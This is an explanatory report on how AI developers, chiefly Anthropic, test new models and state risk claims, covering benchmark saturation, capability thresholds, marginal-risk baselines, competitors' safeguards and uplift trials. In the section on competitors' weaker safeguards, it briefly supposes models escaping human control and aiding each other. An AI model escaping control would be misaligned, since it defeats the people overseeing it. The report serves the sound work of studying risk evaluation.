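# Measuring a New AI Model's Capabilities and Risks Against Earlier Models

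## What developers claim about a new model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text how to answer questions, write software and carry out other tasks. When a company releases a new one, it publishes claims about the model's capabilities and risks. These claims are based on tests, many of which the company runs itself.

Between 7 April and 9 November 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released at least eleven models, about one every three weeks. The models are named by class. Haiku models are small and fast, Sonnet and Opus models are more capable, and the most capable class has two names, Mythos and Fable. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology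 and is generally available, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

A new model does not have to be better than the best one already released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, calls the model the company's best Sonnet but places it behind the Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 but not more capable overall than Fable 5, which had come out six weeks earlier. Whether Opus 5 counts as an advance depends on which of those two models it is compared with.

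### System cards, safety frameworks and thresholds

A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model of 7 April, runs to more than 240 pages. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together and come out on a separate schedule. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that the risk report assesses the overall danger, while each system card describes what one new model changes.

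A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic voluntarily adopted one called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It has a second framework to meet legal duties, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act.

These frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of abilities that would call for stronger protection. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons. Another threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

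A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. Anthropic, for example, treats many of its current models as having CB-1 capabilities and sells them with automatic filters that block dangerous requests. A capability alone also does not determine the marginal risk, which is the risk with the model available minus the risk under a stated baseline.

The developer is the first to rely on the test results. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement about what they mean for risk. In April the company offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

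Customers mostly see a short table of scores, which is only part of what they weigh. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the September release as a possible new pattern, in which a more intelligent model is no longer enough without new tools and answers to customers' concerns. The laws just mentioned make governments depend on the tests, and some government bodies tested Mythos Preview themselves. Outside reviewers also work from the cards, as MCNAIR did when it examined Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

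### How developers test a model

Most of the numbers in a system card come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, which the model works through alone, and a rule for scoring the answers. Once built, a benchmark is fairly cheap to run on another model.

In a human trial, some people do a task with the model and others do it without. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders counted the errors that would have made each protocol fail. Unlike a benchmark, such a trial measures uplift, the change in what people achieve because they have the model. These trials are slow and involve few people, and developers skip them for less capable models. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises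 its system cards, Anthropic (2026) explained that it used only automated tests of Haiku 5.5's biological abilities because the model was not at the frontier.

Readers can't always tell which version of a model produced a score. Developers save snapshots during training, and these can differ in ability. They may also keep a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make the released model refuse harmful requests. Testers use it because refusals look like failures in the score and can hide a model's abilities. The trial with the biologists used a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot, and Anthropic relied on automated tests to argue that this version's relevant abilities matched those of the final model. Two months later, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it had made no direct comparison of this kind for Mythos 5 but expected the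 two versions to be broadly similar.

Anthropic reported the highest score that any snapshot of Mythos Preview reached on its automated chemical and biological tests. This is a cautious way to avoid missing a dangerous ability, but it is less suitable for comparing models, because the maximum of several noisy scores tends to rise with the number of snapshots tested.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task. Its effect can be as large as that of a new model. In one of Anthropic's programming tests, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup in the standard harness and a 427-fold speedup in an experimental one. Mythos Preview, the newer model, achieved a 399-fold speedup in the standard harness, less than Opus 4.6 achieved in the experimental one.

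Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and differences at that level are not very informative. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are alike but well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better model may end.

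Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which means that the top five models' scores were within about 0.6 standard errors of one another. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but this finding is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

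Developers respond to saturation by dropping tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, and it cautions that a developer may also leave out a score because of cost or strategy. Whatever the reason, a reader comparing a new model with one from two years ago has fewer tests with scores for both.

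Saturation also makes safety tests less informative. Anthropic used to give its models a set of AI research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be speeding up research much. Mythos Preview beat the human thresholds on all of them, as had the models just before it, and Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer gave evidence that a model was below the danger point. The scores remove one reason for thinking that Mythos Preview could not speed up research dramatically, but they do not show that it could.

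### Four kinds of claim

A developer can claim that a model achieves a certain score (a level), that it scores higher than its predecessor (a difference), that it improved more than expected from past progress (a trend), or that it has or lacks some dangerous capability (a threshold). Developers often use the same table of results to support all four claims, but each requires different evidence.

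A claim about a model's level of performance needs a description of the test conditions, because nobody could repeat the measurement without one. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. According to the notes, the model had tools, its safeguards were on, and it ran at the highest available effort, the setting that lets a model compute longest before it answers.

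Fable 5.1 scored 65.6% on the same exam, and the conclusion that Fable 5.2 is better at it is a difference claim. Such a claim requires that both models face the same tasks under the same conditions, and that the gap be larger than the error. The same page lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a cybersecurity benchmark called CyScenarioBench, but according to a footnote, each developer's scores come from its own set of tasks. That row therefore gives two levels but no usable difference between the companies. The result can also depend on the measure. On a test of office work called AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders mark against a rubric, but loses by 1785 to 1800 on an Elo rating, a scale for ranking competitors against each other.

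Trend claims also require a series of earlier models on a common scale, an expected rate of progress, and a margin of error around both. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview's gains were above the company's earlier trend, which others have disputed. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index to create a common scale, but most of them were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's place on that scale was uncertain. This saturation weakens trend claims about the most capable models, for which such claims matter most.

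It is harder to support a claim that a model falls below a capability threshold than a claim that it reaches one. One convincing demonstration may be enough to show that a model has an ability. Showing that it lacks the ability requires testers to have tried hard to bring it out, on a test that a capable model would have passed. The threshold's definition also has to stay the same. In April, Anthropic conceded that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a very literal reading of CB-2, which was then defined in terms of "significantly" helping weapon makers. It judged the model by a narrower reading and announced that it would probably revise the text. By June, Anthropic was using a new wording, under which a model must be able to stand in for scarce world-class experts.

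A developer may also discount a high score. In September a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Those reasons are fair, but they leave the company without a working test for that threshold.

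Developers sometimes base a claim about whether a model reaches a risk threshold on a comparison with another model. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 does not reach the company's higher risk thresholds because Opus 5.5 does not reach them and Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests. If the comparison is wrong, the conclusion is unsupported.

### One score, two readings

Thresholds are written in words rather than as test scores, so Anthropic sets a score for each test above which it considers a result notable. No single one of these scores determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they are the closest thing to a pass mark that an outsider can check.

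One of these tests is a long-form virology task, in which a model has to plan a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end. A score of 0.80 is the threshold for notable capability. Anthropic reported 0.81 for Mythos Preview and 0.79 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The new model therefore crossed a threshold that the old one had missed, even though their scores were almost the same. A headline could accurately report either fact alone, but readers would get a very different impression depending on which one it reported.

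The text of the card gives no margin of error for the two scores, so it is unclear whether the 0.02 gap between them is a real difference. For a rough estimate, suppose a score s is the share of n independent questions that a model answers correctly. Its standard error is then about √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues count two models as distinguishable only when the gap between their scores exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the difference. Telling 0.81 from 0.79 by that rule would take about 3,000 questions. The virology task is a long piece of work marked against a rubric, so the formula does not strictly apply, but there is no apparent reason to think the task measures more precisely than a 3,000-question exam.

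The scores of later models illustrate this better than the formula does. The table lists the models in order of release, with their scores on this test and on a second one, which consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. The mark for comparison on the second test is 0.221, the average score of human experts.

| Model | Long-form virology task (mark 0.80) | Virology questions with images (mark 0.221) |
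|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.483 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.81 | 0.574 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.58 (updated software) |

On the long-form task, the scores go above the mark, below it and above it again. The highest belongs to Opus 4.7, which Anthropic rates as less capable overall than Mythos Preview. When Mythos 5 scored below the mark, Anthropic attributed this to the model's shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the rubric rewards, and saw no evidence of a loss of ability. That is plausible, but if shorter answers can lower a score by 0.04, longer ones can raise it by 0.02, and the crossing in April means little. Anthropic did not base its decision on the mark in June either. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and wrote that it would do so by default unless it saw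 compelling evidence to the contrary.

The questions with images show the reverse pattern. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.483, both more than twice the expert average. Opus 4.6 was already far above that average, so the new information is Mythos Preview's 0.091 gain over Opus 4.6. By the same formula, about 230 questions would be enough to detect a difference of that size.

The test software affects scores even here. When Anthropic updated this test for newer models, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. Anthropic regards shifts of this size as meaningless for CB-1, and they give a rough idea of how much a score can change when the model doesn't. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is more than twice the larger shift on the image questions, but only half of it on the long-form task.

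## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Even a well-measured gap between two models' scores is only a gap in capability. To turn it into a statement about risk, a developer has to compare two states of the world, one in which people have the new model and one in which they don't. Marginal risk is the difference between them:

marginal risk = R(world with the model) − R(world under the baseline)

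R can be any measure of harm, such as the probability that someone causes an epidemic with an engineered pathogen within a year, as long as both terms use the same measure. The baseline is the situation the developer compares against, and the developer usually chooses it.

Absolute risk is the total risk in a world that has the model. It can be high while the marginal risk, the part the model adds, is close to zero, if most of the danger was there already. Capability is what a model can do in a test. The risk that follows from it depends on who can get the model, how well its safeguards work, and how well hospitals, software companies and other defenders have prepared. A very capable model that stays inside a company doesn't help outside criminals unless they steal it, whereas a weaker one that anyone can download may help many of them.

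The size of a reported increase in risk depends on the baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of some catastrophe would be 1.0% in a world without AI, is 1.8% with the models already in use, and would be 2.0% with a new model added. Compared with the world without AI, the risk would double, rising by 1.0 percentage point. Compared with the existing models, it would rise by 0.2 points, or about 11%. A developer could truthfully publish either increase, although the absolute risk is 2.0% in both cases.

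The larger figure includes 0.8 points that older models had added before the new one existed, so it measures the risk added by AI as a whole. The smaller figure depends on the order of release. Suppose the new model would have raised the risk from 1.0% to 1.9% if it had come out first. It would then have added 0.9 points, and the older models, coming later, only 0.1. The same model adds less when it comes last because other models already give people much of the same help.

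Real estimates are much rougher than this. The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) is to describe a scenario, estimate each of its parameters for a world without large language models, and then estimate how much the models add. The baseline estimates come from historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement. The paper makes a partial exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because that risk is zero without AI, so the marginal and absolute risks are the same.

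### Origin in the debate on open-weight models

The idea is older than modern AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites its use in nuclear energy and transport. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

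The concept of marginal risk gained ground in AI during a dispute about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for assessing how much risk such a model adds to what closed models and older tools, such as search engines, already make possible. They found too little research to do this for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They criticized claims that open models were dangerous for lacking this evidence, but their finding did not show that the models were safe.

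The reasoning behind marginal risk is hard to fault, since withholding a model protects nobody if it tells people only what a search engine would. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still rely on this reasoning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They would require the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed models, standard checks for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. They also concede that most evaluations still don't compare open models systematically with the alternatives.

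A closed model makes its capabilities less available than an open model with the same capabilities. Developers can filter requests to a closed model, close accounts and withdraw the model, but they can do none of this once people have copies of the weights. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes judging a release only against other available models, and especially judging an open release only against the previous open one.

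Safeguards inside an open model are also easy to remove. According to Tse and colleagues, further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo them. They therefore recommend that developers assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from the weights. Some researchers have done this by training open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and comparing them with other open and closed models. Two models with equal scores at release may score quite differently after such training.

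### Five baselines

Developers have since applied the concept to closed models as well, and they count from several starting points. Each one answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No modern AI, or only the tools of 2023 | How much has AI, including this model, raised the risk? |
| All models now available | How much does this release add to what people can already get? |
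| The developer's own predecessor | What changes when users move from the old model to the new one? |
| A competitor's model | Could someone who is refused help by this model get it from the competitor's? |
| Human performance | Can the model do work that so far required a skilled person? |

Anthropic uses 2023 as a baseline. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview measures biological uplift against the tools of that year. In the trial with biologists, the group that had only the internet came closest to this baseline, while the group with Opus 4.6, the predecessor model, provided a second one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same year in its CB-2 threshold, which concerns work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Those included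 OpenAI's GPT-4, so this baseline already includes some modern AI.

A fixed baseline year can also mislead because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Frontier Model Forum observed in its 2025 report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*. The Forum is an industry body whose members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If laboratory equipment became cheaper after 2023, testers who used the actual world of 2023 as their baseline would wrongly attribute the effect to AI. They could avoid this error by using today's world without the AI of the last few years. Anthropic's footnote describes a hypothetical baseline of this kind, but nobody can observe such a world, so testers have to imitate it.

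A baseline of all available models suits the decision about whether to release a single model. In the invented example, withholding the new model would lower the yearly risk by only 0.2 points, however much risk AI had already added. This baseline changes whenever anyone releases a model, and a developer who uses it needs to know what other companies' models can do.

The predecessor is easier to test, because the developer has it and can run it under the same conditions. Williams and colleagues give the example of Britain's AI Security Institute, which in 2024 tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version. But the comparison is little help in judging risk if a better model is already on sale. Claude Opus 5, for example, could differ a lot from Opus 4.8 while adding almost nothing to what Anthropic's customers could already do with Fable 5.

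Unlike the other baselines, human performance is a standard for a task, not a state of the world. Opus 4.6 beat the human experts on the virology questions with images, so it can supply answers that would otherwise have to come from a person. We can't tell from its score whether would-be attackers lacked access to such people, or whether a lack of such answers was holding them back.

A human baseline works better when an organisation wants an AI system to take over an existing job. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the system directly with the process it would replace. A bank or hospital can then judge whether the new process is riskier than the old one without computing the absolute risk of either. This helps because the correct outcome of a case often comes too late, costs too much to establish or never becomes known.

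### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that contribute most to the risk. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they meant.

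One threshold in the current Anthropic policy still has this problem. The CB-2 threshold has its footnote about 2023, but the CB-1 threshold does not say what "significantly help" is compared with. Many current models might meet CB-1 if the baseline is the tools of 2023, but a new model might not if the baseline is those current models.

Alaga and Chen worry mainly about a move toward post-AI baselines. Each release then raises the baseline for the next, so every model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk and prepare to reduce the total before it reaches that point. Their argument shows that risk can grow this way, but we can't tell from marginal figures alone whether it has.

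The Frontier Model Forum saw the same danger, which it called "risk creep", but it also saw problems with holding to a fixed historical standard. A company that does so may fall behind others with looser safeguards, and may be unable to maintain the standard without industry-wide or international rules. The Forum left the question open. One option it mentioned was for developers to commit to safety standards at least as strict as those prevailing in the industry, and to share enough about their safeguards for others to know what those standards are.

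*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with mature safety-critical fields, which use a stable baseline to judge whether a system is acceptable. AI developers variously measure marginal risk against human performance, earlier states of the world, their own models or their competitors' models, so two companies' statements about marginal risk may describe different quantities.

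The two types of baseline are also useful for different decisions. In the example, a developer can prevent 0.2 points of risk by withholding one model. A government deciding whether to regulate all models needs the 1.0-point figure, and anyone deciding how much to spend on vaccines or cyber defence needs the full 2.0%.

### Competitors' models in safety frameworks

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models in their frameworks.

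Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose first frameworks date from February 2025, use the comparison to help decide whether a model counts as dangerous at all. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model is "critical" only if the scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this means neither model is critical if two could each enable the same attack. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice. Microsoft considers the uplift a model gives beyond available tools and information, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model provides "material" uplift beyond public research or existing tools such as internet search. Those tools might include other companies' models, but Amazon doesn't mention them.

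OpenAI's clause, added in the second version of its framework in April 2025, concerns the safeguards for a model that already counts as dangerous. If another developer releases a system with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to back this up. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards does little to limit the adjustment if the other developer has almost none.

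Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, under which it may adjust security levels for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of other public models. The earlier version of this provision, as the Frontier Model Forum quoted it, required that those other models "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", which was some evidence that the capability was harmless. The September version instead requires that they have weaker security, which is evidence only that someone else protects the capability less.

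Frameworks change often, so each of these clauses needs a date, and any of these five companies may have changed its wording since October 2025. Companies' announcements don't always mention every change. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, describes a developer that announced a new schedule for its risk reports but didn't mention that it had dropped an older rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. The old rule and the new schedule match those in Anthropic's policy.

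Anthropic's clause on competitors has changed the most. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 the condition was much weaker. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the added risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

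Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version on Anthropic's website on 2 December, contains neither that clause nor the rule to which it was an exception. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to bringing its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. Competitors' conduct therefore matters more in the new policy than in the old one, even though no clause permits Anthropic to match a rival's weaker safeguards.

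In its risk reports, Anthropic must now assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if its marginal contribution is limited. If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how this affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. When such reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

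An appendix sets out three commitments related to competitors, all of which call for stronger safeguards. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, again delaying if necessary. It will also make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is similar. None of the three commitments covers a close race against a careless competitor, which the old clause addressed.

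### The argument from a competitor's weaker safeguards

Suppose that developer A has strong safeguards and developer B has weak ones. The case for letting A relax runs as follows.

1. B has released a model with the same dangerous capability as A's.
2. B's safeguards are weaker than A's.
3. People whom A's safeguards would stop can use B's model instead.
4. A's safeguards therefore prevent little harm, and relaxing them would add little to the total risk.
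5. Safeguards cost money and time, and may put A at a disadvantage.
6. A may therefore relax them.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave a justification similar to the fourth step. None of the six companies mentioned competitive disadvantage in this context. Williams and colleagues suggest it themselves as a likely concern.

A first has to establish the facts about B's model, which is difficult even for a company's own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, A may have only published claims, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare, as with the CyScenarioBench scores for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber. Companies have occasionally worked together on evaluations, which would help but requires B's cooperation.

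Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, and testers who only watch a model's behaviour may miss others, such as steps taken before release. Two developers can also reach equally good protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work. A developer under commercial pressure is likely to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitor's.

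Even if A gets all this right, it still has to show that people would switch to B's model. A terrorist may not know that B's model would help, or may find it hard to run, especially if it is an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware. If A's model is the famous one, relaxing its safeguards helps people who would never have looked for help elsewhere. An attacker may also get more from two models than from either alone, a possibility for which Williams and colleagues cite *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. For instance, B's model might be better at planning and A's at writing software.

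The idea of switching doesn't apply to accidents. If B's chatbot gives some users dangerous medical advice and A drops its own protection against this, A's users are at risk as well as B's, and the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Risks from the models' own behaviour can add up in a similar way. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Two escaped models might also help each other. The combined chance would be smaller if the models shared a flaw and so tended to fail together, but relaxing A's safeguards would still add risk.

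The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse by well-informed people, when B's model is free to download, well known and easy to use. In that narrow case, A's refusals may achieve very little. The frameworks that Williams and colleagues reviewed did not describe how a company would check whether this case applies.

Even correct judgements of marginal risk can lead to a bad result if every company makes them. Under this rule, the least careful developer sets the standard for all the others, whereas GAMAB takes the existing state of the art as its minimum. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They know of similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories are strictly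 regulated.

Anthropic's current policy includes another version of the argument, which does not depend on safeguards being useless. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It added that it would strongly consider pausing even where its commitments did not require it.

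On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Competitors can still release models in the meantime, so their response will be some evidence about whether one company pausing alone has the effect that Anthropic feared.

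### Objections to the measure itself

Two reasons for measuring marginal risk do not depend on the argument from competitors. First, anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk the release would add, because the decision cannot change the risk that exists anyway. Second, marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, but comparing two tools can be informative even when both probabilities are uncertain. Williams and colleagues accept the measure in general for these reasons, but object to one use of it.

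Some critics reject marginal risk altogether as a standard for imposing risk on other people. They compare AI developers with a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. If a second laboratory is equally careless, the first has no better excuse than before. The example is persuasive about blame, but less so about consequences. The second laboratory doesn't reduce the harm the first would do if a virus escaped, so the first one's marginal risk, correctly calculated, is still close to 1% a month, which would be unacceptable by this standard too. The measure is lenient only where one source of harm makes another redundant.

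Courts have had to deal with such cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without working at that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. A developer that recognised a danger and later weakened its safeguards because a competitor had done so might also be in a poor legal position, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

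The critics' second complaint is that marginal reasoning treats everyone else's conduct as fixed. Each developer takes the others' models as given, although all of them might prefer an agreement under which nobody builds such dangerous models. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis relative to the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, and the critics dispute that these risks are unavoidable. A developer that expects to influence its competitors, by example or by lobbying for regulation, should include this influence in its estimate, even though that is difficult, because leaving it out assumes it is zero.

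Defenders answer that people who work at AI companies seldom justify their work by arguing that the harm is small. These workers believe their presence makes a good outcome more likely, for instance through safety research. This is also a claim about marginal effects, but it counts benefits as well as harms, and it needs the same care about the baseline. The critics reply that they object to using marginal risk as an official standard, whatever motives individuals have.

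The critics also argue from the number of developers. There are perhaps three to ten companies at the frontier, so one company's share of the risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still far too much. But shares don't work like this when any one company could cause the whole disaster, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the first to do so has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. If it succeeds, its AI prevents later disasters. The total risk is then:

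| Number of developers | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.00% | 72.00 points |
| 2 | 86.40% | 14.40 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

With three developers, each can correctly say that the risk would be only 2.88 points lower without it. These marginal risks add up to 8.64 of the 89.28 total points, and no developer's marginal risk includes the other 80.64.

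## Uplift and how trials measure it

Developers cannot estimate a model's marginal risk without knowing its uplift. For one person and one task, uplift is the result that person would get with the model minus the result the same person would get without it. Nobody can observe both, because someone who has done the task once is no longer new to it. Trials therefore compare two groups:

uplift = average result of people given the model − average result of similar people not given it

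The comparison works only if the groups are similar. If people could choose their group, the keenest or most skilled might choose the model more often, and part of the difference in results would come from the people rather than the model. A randomised controlled trial therefore assigns people at random to groups, called arms, one with the model and one without it (the control arm). The arms then differ at the start only by chance, which matters less as the arms get larger.

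Some organisations use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it to mean the change from one model version to the next, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to mean the help that bad actors get with harmful tasks. The word also suggests an improvement, although a model's effect can be zero or negative.

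### The model alone, the user and the user's impression

People who use a model may do better or worse than its benchmark scores suggest. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 biology novices difficult computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices had only the internet in one condition, and also had several mid-2025 models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, in the other. On the image-based virology questions that appear in Anthropic's system cards, novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, while experts without AI scored 0.222.

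The models often did even better alone than novices did using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, the models scored 0.605 alone, while novices using them scored 0.422. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211, but some participants had found questions from that exam online, which may have helped them.

Users' own impressions can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided for each task whether they could use AI. The outcome measure was

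S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

S was +19%, so the tasks took longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from +2% to +39%. Before starting, the programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Uplift on a task also differs from harm in the world. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

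Trials cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and persistence may be quite different. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One warned that a trial can cover only a few of the routes to a harmful goal, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

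### Differences and ratios

If one model raises the share of people who complete a task from 5% to 10%, and another raises the share on a different task from 40% to 80%, both provide twofold uplift. But if 1,000 people attempted each task, the first model would add 50 successes and the second would add 400.

A third measure, the odds ratio, adds to the confusion for readers. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The table compares the measures and shows roughly how many people each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the conventional 5% significance level.

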